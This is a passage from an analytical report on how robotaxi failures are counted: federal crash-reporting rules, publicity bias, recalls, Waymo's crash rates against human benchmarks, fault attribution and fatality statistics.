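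Incident databases that draw on news coverage inherit these preferences, and they may also combine several incidents into one entry. *Waymo Recalls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis Over AI Navigation Flaw in U.S* (2026), an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, is a single AI-generated summary of the June recall over freeway construction zones, which followed 13 incidents. A researcher who counted entries would count all 13 as one failure. To measure how strongly a database favours strange events, researchers would need to compare it with a company's complete list of failures.

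### What the Standing General Order covers

Federal crash reports depend less on whether an incident makes a good story. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which took effect on 16 June 2025, requires the companies it names to report certain crashes if the automated driving system was in use at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended. A crash means a physical impact that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. A company may have to report a crash even if its robotaxi touched nothing. For example, the robotaxi may have contributed to a crash if it braked abruptly and another driver swerved into a parked car.

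Companies have five days to report a crash in which someone dies or goes to hospital, a vehicle strikes a pedestrian or cyclist, an airbag inflates, or a vehicle has to be towed. They report less serious crashes by the middle of the following month. Companies can be fined up to $27,874 per violation per day for late or missing reports, so the required reports are probably fairly complete.

| Example | Before 16 June 2025 | Since 16 June 2025 |
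|---|---|---|
| Robotaxi hits a cyclist | Reportable | Reportable within five days |
| Robotaxi hits a parked car, with $500 of damage | Reportable | Reportable monthly |
| Another driver bumps a robotaxi, with $3,000 of damage | Reportable | Reportable monthly |
| Another driver bumps a robotaxi, with $500 of damage | Reportable | Not reportable |
| Robotaxi passes a stopped school bus without contact | Not reportable | Not reportable |

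A robotaxi that hits something, or crashes on its own, triggers a report even if the property damage is below the $1,000 threshold. According to Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*, a law firm's summary, the crashes that no longer have to be reported are those in which another vehicle hits the robotaxi, does less than $1,000 of damage and causes no other serious consequence. FleetOwner's *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations* (2025) describes the threshold as a new requirement to report incidents with more than $1,000 in property damage, which is easy to misread as exempting all smaller crashes.

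NHTSA explains in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) that it wanted to filter out many incidents in which another vehicle had struck a stationary robotaxi. After reviewing thousands of reports, it judged that minor bumps were less likely to yield information it could act on. Filtering them out is reasonable for finding defects, but it changes the apparent mix of failures. The invented fleet from earlier had 80 crashes caused by other drivers, ten ordinary errors and ten failures in unspecified situations. If 40 of the 80 fall below the new threshold, the number of reports drops from 100 to 60, and the share from unspecified situations rises from 10% to 17% even though the cars drive as before.

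NHTSA warns that the totals in its charts can exceed the number of crashes, partly because several companies may report the same crash with different details. The 2025 amendment reduced this duplication by letting one company report for all of them, unless another has different information.

### Investigations and recalls

NHTSA uses the crash reports, consumer complaints and media reports to decide what to investigate, so an investigation can reveal failures that did not involve a crash. Its investigation of Waymo, opened in May 2024, began with 22 reports of possible traffic violations or unexpected behaviour. Baron writes that 17 of these were collisions. The order would not have required Waymo to report the other five.

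Once NHTSA is examining one kind of failure, it tends to collect more examples, which helps make repeated, ordinary errors visible. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* notes that NHTSA released the letter in which the Austin district listed 19 school bus violations. Few of these would have made national news individually. But because press coverage helps determine what the agency investigates, a failure that attracts no attention at first may also be less likely to attract it later.

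A recall depends on the company's judgment that its vehicles have a safety defect. The law requires manufacturers to report such defects even without a crash. Regulators can also apply pressure, and Ballard Spahr (2023), another law firm, reports that NHTSA used the crash data to encourage several voluntary recalls. Recalls have revealed failures that did no damage, such as the closed-lane incidents. Faults that engineers can reproduce and describe probably lead to recalls more often, because a strange, one-off event with no clear cause is harder to turn into a defect notice.

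Recalls can also be slow. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026) reports that the robotaxi that lost sight of a police officer crashed on 8 May 2026. Waymo began updating its cars in mid-September and filed the recall on 19 November, more than six months after the crash. The article says the timing was partly due to discussions between Waymo and NHTSA about how robotaxis should handle manual traffic control. The crash may have appeared in the federal data much earlier, but the data would not necessarily have shown that an officer was involved.

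### How publicity distorts a share

Suppose a fleet has 1,000 failures, 100 of them in unusual situations and 900 in ordinary ones. Unusual failures become public 30% of the time and ordinary ones 2% of the time. These figures are invented. The public then learns of

100 × 0.30 = 30 unusual failures and 900 × 0.02 = 18 ordinary ones.

Unusual failures make up 30 of the 48 public cases, or 62.5%, although their true share is 10%. Nobody has lied or misclassified anything.

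Anyone who knew the two publicity rates could undo the distortion by dividing each public count by its rate:

30 / 0.30 = 100 and 18 / 0.02 = 900.

To recover the share, it is enough to know how many times more likely an unusual failure is to become public. If that ratio is k, and the public cases include U unusual and O ordinary failures, then

true share = U / (U + k × O).

In the example, k is 0.30/0.02, or 15. The same 48 public cases would imply very different true shares for other values of k.

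| How many times more likely an unusual failure is to become public | True share implied by 30 unusual and 18 ordinary public cases |
|---|---|
| 1 | 62.5% |
| 5 | 25% |
| 15 | 10% |
| 30 | 5% |

Outsiders do not know k, because calculating it requires a count of the failures that stayed private. Even the company can count only the failures that its own monitoring or somebody else has detected. The ratio also varies over time and by place. Once the Austin district began counting violations, a Waymo car that passed a school bus there was much more likely to attract attention than one that did so in a city where nobody was counting.

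Researchers can sometimes estimate the unknown total number of failures from two separate lists. Suppose bystander videos show 40 ordinary failures, police logs show 50, and ten appear in both. The videos captured ten of the 50 failures in the logs, or 20%. If they also captured 20% of all ordinary failures, there were 40/0.20, or 200, in total. Ecologists use this method to estimate animal populations from repeated trapping. Researchers could apply it to unusual failures too and compare the two totals.

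The method requires the lists to be independent, and lists of robotaxi failures often are not. People tend to film police chases, and popular videos draw regulators' attention. Under the Standing General Order, a company must report a qualifying crash even if it knows about the crash only from the media and has not verified the facts. Such links make the lists overlap more than they would by chance, so the method underestimates the total. If the links are stronger for unusual failures, the estimated share will be wrong too.

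### The closed-lane recall as a test

A recall filing partly corrects for the bias toward publicized failures, because the company may list failures that no bystander filmed. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) draws on the filing for recall 26E086, which lists the 11 closed-lane incidents of October and November.

Before Waymo filed the recall, California's Department of Motor Vehicles had named two incidents, the closure near Burlingame and the traffic break, which together involved four cars. If Waymo counted each car separately, as it seems to have done for the three that entered closed lanes on 9 November, four of the 11 were already public. The figure is three if Waymo did not treat the traffic break as a closed lane, which is unclear. The remaining seven or eight were probably new to the public when the filing appeared.

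The incidents became public in different ways. The strangest scene, the traffic break, became widely known without any official disclosure. Potter (2026) notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the clip circulated widely before anyone outside knew about the state's order. The Burlingame incident came out through the regulator, whose order of 11 November became public on 17 November. The others seem to have come out through the company.

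The June recall shows a similar pattern. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* lists the recall's 13 incidents and gives a passenger's account of only one ride, in which police chased the car. These two recalls fit the idea that dramatic or unusual failures get more publicity, but they contain far too few unusual cases to estimate k. They also leave out any closed-lane entry that Waymo failed to detect or did not list.

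### Unusual failures that leave no crash report

Crash data can have the opposite bias and hide unusual failures. A robotaxi that cannot interpret a scene may stop or hesitate, as its designers probably intended. A car that stalls in a power cut, as many of Waymo's did in San Francisco, produces no crash report unless there is a collision. In 2026 NHTSA declined to require companies to report near misses, or cases in which automation successfully intervened, because this would increase their reporting burden.

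If half of the ordinary failures among the same 1,000 ended in a reportable crash but only a tenth of the unusual ones did, the federal data would contain 450 ordinary failures and ten unusual ones. The unusual share would be about 2% in the federal data, compared with 62.5% in an estimate based on news coverage and a true share of 10%. If unusual situations were instead more likely to end in a crash, the federal data would exaggerate their share. Outsiders cannot tell which is the case from crash reports alone.

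Freedom Bunker reports that California rules adopted on 28 April 2026 let police cite companies for their cars' traffic violations. These citations could provide another record of failures that don't involve a crash. Like any count of rule violations, they should mostly capture familiar situations.

Companies can also ask NHTSA to withhold some details of a reportable crash as confidential business information. These include parts of the narrative, which the companies write themselves, the software version, and whether the vehicle was inside its operational design domain. If the agency agrees, outsiders cannot see the written description of the scene or the field that comes closest to recording whether the system was designed for it. A collision with a pickup swinging out behind a tow truck could then look like any other collision with a pickup in the public data.

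### "Edge case" as a public explanation

The way a failure is described can also make an ordinary one seem unusual, which adds to the distortion from publicity. Baron reports that Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, called the Atlanta school bus incident of September 2025 an "edge case" for a robotaxi. The phrase suggests that the car generally drives well and met something exceptional, but Waymo later traced such incidents to a faulty software release.

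Stopped school buses were already a named category, so the label is wrong under the narrow definition. Koopman's much broader definition would allow it, which makes it hard to object when a company applies the term to a routine error.

In November 2026, Waymo similarly called its freeway failures "largely isolated incidents", according to Potter. A year earlier, as the freeway service began, Waymo's software engineering director, Pierre Kreitmann, told Baron that construction and law enforcement activities can be different on freeways. He also mentioned motorcyclists riding between lanes, hydroplaning, animals and crashed vehicles. He said Waymo had studied all these cases deeply and made sure that its system could handle them.

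## Crash statistics for driverless fleets and human drivers

Crash rates depend less on publicity than news reports do, because companies must report every crash with an injury or an airbag deployment. Rates also account for how far the fleet drives. The best evidence covers Waymo's driverless cars, which crash much less often per mile than human drivers in the same cities. That evidence is less useful for explaining the crashes that still happen.

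### How to build a fair benchmark

Comparing crash rates requires crash counts and miles driven for both the fleet and human drivers, and most of the difficulty is in making the two sets of figures comparable. In *Examining accident reports involving autonomous vehicles in California*, Favarò, Nader and colleagues (2017) calculated that automated test vehicles drove 42,017 miles between crashes on average, against about 500,000 for conventional vehicles. But California required the testing companies to report crashes with any amount of damage, while many human drivers don't report minor ones. In *Characteristics Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Pre-crash Scenarios*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) still cited these figures as a sign of large safety gaps.

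A study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by car insurers, shows how much the reporting threshold matters. After removing duplicates and incidents that were not really crashes, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, found 372 crashes of driverless Waymo cars in federal reports from July 2021 to December 2024. The cars drove about 50 million miles, so they had 7.4 crashes per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles. Comparing these two rates directly would make Waymo's cars look nearly twice as dangerous as human drivers.

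The researchers then read the description of each crash and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They counted 64 of the 372 as reportable, which gives a rate of 1.28 per million miles, 68% below the human rate. To be cautious, they included 39 crashes that were only "maybe" reportable. Without those, the reduction would be about 88%.

The benchmark should also cover the same places and types of road as the driverless fleet. The comparison on Waymo's website uses police records from the counties where it operates, leaves out freeways, and counts only passenger vehicles. It also weights each part of a city by how much Waymo's cars drive there, because crash rates are generally higher in dense districts. Waymo could not adjust for time of day, because the data on human mileage are annual averages.

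Waymo also corrects for injury crashes not reported to the police, which it estimates at 32% of the total. This raises the human rate to 3.77 injury crashes per million miles. Without the correction, the human rate would be about 2.6, and Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82% to about 74%. The correction is reasonable, but it relies on a national estimate that may not fit every city.

Comparisons between driverless fleets and human drivers can also mislead when they count different things. A collision between two cars is one crash but involves two crashed vehicles, and a fleet operator's figures count the operator's own vehicles. Waymo gives national rates for 2022 of 1.9 police-reported crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Comparing a fleet with the lower figure would make one with an average crash rate look about three-quarters worse than average.

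These choices can greatly change the human figure. For San Francisco, Waymo estimates that human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues estimate 1.27. Their area includes Oakland and other surrounding places where Waymo's cars did not drive, and they do not correct for unreported crashes. They also leave out Waymo injury crashes that a reasonable person would not have reported. Waymo's injury crash rate in the city is 90% lower than the human rate by its own method and about 76% lower by theirs. Waymo's rate is therefore lower even when the human benchmark is about a fifth as high, but the exact size of the advantage is uncertain.

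### Waymo's record to June 2026

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than its human benchmark. Crashes that deploy an airbag in any vehicle are also 82% less frequent, and crashes with a serious injury or a death are 95% less frequent, with about three where human drivers would have had 58. These figures include crashes that other people caused.

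The reduction varies considerably between types of injury crash.

| Type of injury crash | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Front of one vehicle into the rear of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% |
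| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Secondary crash | 55 | 23 | 59% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |
| All types, including some not listed | about 1,023 | about 182 | 82% |

Single-vehicle crashes are especially informative because there is usually no other driver to blame. Waymo has only about half as many front-to-rear injury crashes per mile as expected of human drivers, but they make up a larger share of its injury crashes, about 48% compared with 17%.

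In a September 2026 post, Waymo claimed that at least 841 people had avoided injury, based on the difference between expected and actual injury crashes. That number depends on the benchmark and would be about 510 without the correction for unreported crashes.

Waymo pays for this work and supplies much of the data, so others need to be able to check it. The company publishes its mileage and a list of the federal reports behind its counts, and its staff have had the method peer reviewed. The fullest published version is *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), by Kusano and colleagues, which covers 56.7 million miles and appeared in *Traffic Injury Prevention*. According to Jang's summary, the largest reduction was in intersection crashes between vehicles, as in the later figures.

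The insurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo on a study of liability claims, which reflect fault more closely than a count of all crashes does because people file them against the party they hold responsible. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that, over 25.3 million miles, property damage claims against Waymo were 88% less frequent than for the overall driving population, and bodily injury claims were 92% less frequent. Compared with people driving recent cars, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so newer brakes and safety features explain little of the difference. Waymo says this study is still under peer review, though an earlier one, over 3.8 million miles, has passed it.

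The IIHS study is a preprint submitted to a journal. It is the most independent of the four sources because IIHS paid for it, but it still relies on Waymo's mileage data, and two of its authors wrote recommendations for such studies together with Waymo staff. Avoiding the vehicle ahead is an ordinary driving task, and in two-vehicle crashes, Waymo's cars rear-ended another vehicle at a rate 91% below that of human drivers. The estimate rests on only two crashes, so the true reduction could plausibly be from 63% to 98%. Other vehicles rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often than they rear-ended human drivers, but that difference could be due to chance.

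Waymo's advantage has held steady as its fleet has grown. *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers*, an article in Timothy Lee's newsletter Understanding AI, reports 13 airbag crashes over Waymo's first 44 million miles in Phoenix and San Francisco, compared with 78 expected for human drivers. The 83% reduction is almost the same as the one after 271.3 million miles in five areas. If local customs and road layouts missing from the training data caused a large part of all crashes, one might expect the advantage to shrink as Waymo moved to new cities. The steady advantage is weak evidence against the claim, though, because Waymo chooses its cities and prepares for them, and because other drivers cause most of the crashes counted.

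### Conditions that flatter the comparison

The figures cover surface streets in cities with little snow. They exclude freeways, including those where Waymo's cars entered closed lanes in 2026. Even if freeways were included, those incidents would count only if someone had been hurt or an airbag had deployed. In the IIHS study, nearly half of Waymo's police-reportable crashes happened on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or lower, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Teoh and colleagues could not correct for this difference because they lacked mileage by speed limit. Waymo's weighting by district probably corrects for some of it.

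About half of the Waymo cars in these crashes were empty, so there were fewer people to injure. Jang estimates that occupancy accounts for about 42% of the apparent difference in severity between driverless and human crashes. In that study, somebody was hurt in 14% of serious crashes with an empty driverless car, 44% of those with an occupied one and 66% of human drivers' crashes. Occupied and empty robotaxis may also make different kinds of trips, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of occupancy. But airbags in a Waymo car deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and Waymo finds similarly large reductions when it counts airbag deployments.

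Remote assistance is a more serious complication. Waymo says its cars can ask a human agent for help in "certain challenging or uncommon situations", and that this is part of the reason it has been able to expand safely. Because the low crash rate depends on both the cars and the staff, it cannot show how well the trained networks alone would handle uncommon situations, which is what the claim about unspecified situations is about.

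Waymo argues that its low crash rates show that its system can handle many of the challenges people meet over a lifetime. It adds that at its scale, a pedestrian suddenly appearing from behind a parked car or a driver running a red light is a regular event. This is a good argument about those two situations, because any fleet of that size will encounter and record them many times. But the fleet has probably not yet met a situation that occurs once in a billion miles, so its crash rates are weak evidence of how the system would handle one.

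### Fleets other than Waymo's

Only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), so nobody can calculate comparable crash rates for the other American fleets.

Tesla publishes figures for its supervised driving software, but they don't measure the safety of the software alone. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) explains that a human supervisor is part of that system, so its safety depends partly on how well the person monitors it. The paper also notes that recent industry safety figures generally use average drivers as the benchmark instead of matched vehicles or drivers. For its robotaxis in Austin, Tesla reported two injury crashes in July 2025 and none from August to mid-March 2026. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) says it is hard to conclude anything from this because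 Tesla redacts almost all the important information from its reports, including the descriptions of what happened.

Zoox, which carries passengers in Las Vegas, had five injury crashes over the same months. In one, an oncoming car accelerated abruptly, the Zoox vehicle braked, and another driver hit it from behind. May Mobility, which runs small services in several cities, had two injury crashes. In one, a safety driver fell asleep with a hand on the steering wheel, which stopped the car from steering, and it hit a fire hydrant. Without mileage, these counts show only that such crashes occur.

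Apollo Go, Baidu's Chinese service, announced in February 2026 that it had covered over 118 million driverless miles. The Chinese government publishes no crash data, and the researcher Steven Shladover told Understanding AI that censors remove people's posts about automated vehicle crashes. In early April, Apollo Go's cars appeared to shut down across Wuhan, some on freeways, and several crashes seem to have followed. If so, one fault caused many failures at once, as in the San Francisco power cut.

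Waymo's results should not be extended to these companies. Chen and Shladover (2024), in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, compared early driverless crash rates in San Francisco with a human benchmark, using about a million miles driven by Waymo and three-quarters of a million by Cruise. Waymo crashed less often per mile than the benchmark, while Cruise crashed significantly more often. Both companies used similar technology in the same city, so neither the city nor the general approach alone explains Waymo's record.

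### Who caused the crashes

Several researchers have tried to separate the crashes that the automated system caused from those that other people caused. Teoh and colleagues judged who or what was the primary contributor to each crash, and accepted a judgment when two of the three authors agreed. Of the 64 police-reportable crashes of driverless Waymo cars, they attributed five to the car, five possibly to the car, and the other 54 (84%) to somebody or something else. Cruise's cars were the primary contributor in six of 41 crashes and possibly in three more.

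A car that was hit was not automatically considered blameless. Across all companies, with or without a supervising driver, the automated vehicle struck the other vehicle in only three of the 53 police-reportable front-to-rear crashes. It was the likely or possible primary contributor in seven, so in at least four of those seven it had not hit another vehicle from behind.

*Very few of Waymo's most serious crashes were Waymo's fault*, an article in the newsletter Understanding AI, reviews federal reports on 45 Waymo crashes that caused an injury or deployed an airbag between mid-February and mid-August 2025. Four did not involve a driving mistake by anyone. In one, a front wheel came off a Waymo car in Austin. In the other three, a passenger getting out opened a door into a passing bicycle or scooter. Of the remaining 41 crashes, 37 seemed to be mostly or wholly the fault of others, including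 24 in which another vehicle hit a stationary Waymo car.

The later article covers 78 crashes from mid-August 2025 to mid-March 2026. In 48 of them another vehicle hit the Waymo car from behind, and in another 24 it was hit from some other direction. According to the newsletter, when Waymo's cars made mistakes they were almost always too cautious, often stopping in a bad place. In the worst example, a routing error sent a car not cleared for freeways onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge. There was no shoulder, so the car stopped in the right-hand lane. More than two minutes later an SUV tried to pass it and hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below.

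Nothing touched the Waymo car in that crash. Waymo leaves such crashes out of its comparison because police data do not include vehicles that made no contact. This keeps the comparison consistent, but it means a robotaxi can contribute to a dramatic crash without affecting Waymo's published crash rate.

Li, Wang and colleagues selected 322 crashes from California's reports for April 2018 to January 2024, each involving a vehicle in autonomous mode and one other party. Three rear-end scenarios made up 55% of these crashes. The largest group, at 33%, was crashes into a stopped vehicle. Damage to the automated vehicles was most often at the rear.

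Only 17 crashes happened at intersections, but they did more damage. The researchers examined the causes of 15, and in nine of them another driver had run a stop sign or a red light. This is weaker evidence about fault than it appears, because the researchers analysed only what the conventional vehicles' drivers had done and so could not have identified a mistake by the automated vehicle as a cause.

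### How far to trust the descriptions

Most of these readings depend on descriptions that the companies wrote, and the wording skewed the output of the language model that Jang used. Despite instructions to ignore fault and use only the geometry of the contact, the model estimated that the automated vehicle did the striking 4.1% of the time, compared with 10.7% based on the contact areas.

Jang found a similar problem in other tests in the same study. The model changed its answer about 18% of the time when Jang altered 50 descriptions in ways that should not have affected whether a crash was serious enough to report to the police, such as changing the company's name. It was much more reliable when the description contained a clear reason to call the police, but the companies often left such reasons out. In about 18% of crashes where an airbag deployed, the model answered "no" because the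 description never mentioned the airbag.

Company wording could also sway human readers, though probably less than it swayed the model. Teoh and colleagues judged the automated vehicle to be the striking one in 14% of the police-reportable crashes in their sample, more than the 10.7% Jang found from contact areas. The samples differ somewhat, but if the wording had misled the human readers as badly as it misled the model, their figure should have been well below Jang's. However, judging who contributed most to a crash is harder than judging who struck whom, and contact areas are not enough to determine it.

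Jang's main result compares the mix of crash types for driverless fleets with the mix for human drivers, which avoids the question of fault. Two differences held under every definition of a reportable crash that Jang tried. Crashes involving a left turn across oncoming traffic made up a smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones (between 0.23 and 0.46 times as large), and so did single-vehicle crashes (between 0.19 and 0.56 times). The left-turn result is less secure, because the federal data can't be used to check directly how accurately the model identified those turns.

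Waymo's cars have 97% fewer single-vehicle injury crashes per mile than human drivers, so a low share of these crashes in its fleet's total is unlikely to be just the result of other people hitting its cars often. Single-vehicle crashes include hitting a pole or leaving the road, which are typical results of inattention. On this evidence, driverless cars seldom make the ordinary mistakes that cause people to crash alone.

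Jang also found that driverless cars were often stationary when a collision happened, including in 65% of sideswipes between vehicles going the same way, compared with 6% for human-driven vehicles in the same position. This fits with other drivers causing many of the crashes, but also with Understanding AI's criticism that Waymo's cars stop where they shouldn't, since a stopped car can obstruct others without hitting anything.

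### What the rates imply about the remaining failures

The IIHS figures allow a rough estimate of how often Waymo's system causes a police-reportable crash. Five to ten crashes in 50 million miles is 0.1 to 0.2 per million. For human drivers, suppose that every crash has one primary contributor. There are about 1.8 vehicles per crash on average, so the human rate is

4.06 / 1.8 ≈ 2.3 per million miles.

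Waymo's rate would then be 4% to 9% of the human rate. This comparison is cruder than the main result but more relevant to the claim, because it removes most crashes that other people caused. It does not show that Waymo's system drives better than a careful person, because the human average includes drunk and distracted drivers.

Ordinary errors can't cause more crashes than the system causes in total, so the estimate implies that ordinary errors lead to a police-reportable crash at most about once in five million miles, much less often than people's errors do. The argument from rare situations depends on this, since unspecified situations can cause most failures only if engineers have made ordinary errors rare.

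But the same limit applies to unspecified situations, which together caused at most about one police-reportable crash per five million miles on the streets where Waymo drove, with remote help available. Allowing for chance, the true rate could be as high as one per 2.7 million miles. Rare situations may still account for most of the remaining danger, but that danger has been small for this fleet.

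The overall crash rate would barely change if either group did. If Waymo's system had caused 20 of these crashes instead of ten, the total would have risen from 64 to 74, and the reduction compared with human drivers would have been about 64% instead of 68%. The margin of error is too large to distinguish the two. The number and type of the system's own failures can therefore change a lot while the crash rate stays steady.

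No public dataset divides crashes into familiar and unspecified situations, and the existing categories are poor substitutes. Li, Wang and colleagues placed 315 of their 322 crashes in one of the federal regulator's named scenarios, but those scenarios describe only who was moving where, so a match doesn't show that the situation was specified. Under the IIHS coding rules, the crash in which a woman was thrown in front of a Cruise robotaxi would count as a pedestrian crash, the same as any other in which a robotaxi hit a pedestrian.

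Understanding AI's two articles give a little more detail, because they describe at least twelve crashes in which the Waymo car may have shared some responsibility. Ten involved familiar things:

- a truck squeezing past on a narrow street, in two cases
- a merge into a lane where traffic had stopped
- a cat in the road, and in another case a dog
- a cyclist crossing against a red light
- the child who ran out in Santa Monica
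- a no-stopping zone in which the car had stopped
- a nearby emergency vehicle, which the car detected but which may not have existed
- a freeway with no shoulder to stop on, in the US 101 crash

In another, the car started to move, then stopped and turned on its hazard lights, and a vehicle hit it from behind. Waymo did not explain why the car had stopped. The twelfth is a better candidate for the narrow reading. In Scottsdale, Arizona, a teenager opened the door of a Waymo car travelling at 35 mph and got out. The car braked hard but ran over his foot at 4 mph, then stayed on it for more than eight minutes until emergency workers lifted the car off. Staying still after hitting a person would have been right for the Cruise robotaxi that dragged a woman, but it was wrong here. Waymo may have considered that a person could be trapped under a wheel, particularly after the Cruise crash, but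 no public information shows whether it had.

These twelve crashes are a better sample than the famous accidents because the newsletter chose them by severity, not by strangeness. One in twelve would be a low share for unspecified situations, but the sample is very small, and the system may have made no error in some of the others. The descriptions could also leave out whatever made a familiar scene unusual. The broad reading remains untested because nobody outside Waymo knows how many trucks on narrow streets its training data contain.

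The ten crashes in the IIHS study are too few to estimate precisely what share happen in unspecified situations, even if every one were classified correctly. If five were in unspecified situations, the true share could be anywhere from about 19% to 81%. At a rate of 0.2 per million miles, Waymo would have had about 54 crashes like those in the study by June 2026, enough to estimate the share to within about 13 percentage points. Waymo could attempt this with its own records if it defined the categories before looking at the crashes.

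### How many deaths to expect

Deaths matter most and are the hardest outcome to study. In the areas and years of the IIHS study, human drivers were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times over 222 billion miles on surface streets, or about 2.2 times per 100 million miles. At that rate, Waymo's mileage to June 2026 would produce

271.3 million × 2.2 / 100 million ≈ 6

involvements in fatal crashes. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives a lower national rate of 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles, which would mean three or four deaths over the same distance. The national rate covers every type of road, and the IIHS figure counts each vehicle in a fatal crash, so a collision between two cars counts twice.

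At least one fatal crash has involved a driverless Waymo car. In September 2025 a motorcyclist in Tempe ran into the back of one that was turning into a parking lot, and another car then hit him. If six fatal crashes were expected at the human rate, the chance of seeing no more than one would be about 1.7%, which suggests a real improvement over human drivers. If there had been two, the chance of seeing no more than that would be 6.2%, above the usual 5% threshold. If only three or four were expected, seeing just one would be unremarkable. Any conclusion about fatal crashes therefore depends on one or two events and on the choice of benchmark. Waymo says it has not driven enough to detect a statistically significant difference in deaths.

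Learning what kind of situation causes fatal failures would take far longer. If unspecified situations led Waymo's system to kill somebody once every 300 million miles on average, there would be about a 40% chance that no such death had happened by June 2026. In that case, the crash record would look the same whether the danger came from one rare kind of situation, came from a thousand, or did not exist.

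Serious injuries are more common, but still too few to show whether unspecified situations cause most failures. By Waymo's count, its cars were in about three crashes with a serious injury or worse. Nothing in the data suggests that its system caused all three in unspecified situations. Even if it had, the true share of failures caused by such situations could be as low as 37%.

To study fatal crashes without waiting for its own vehicles to have them, Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes involving human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its driving system in place of one of the drivers. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence that it would avoid many of the errors that kill people now. But every crash in the set came from a situation that a human driver had mishandled,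 so the study cannot identify situations that people handle easily and a trained system does not.
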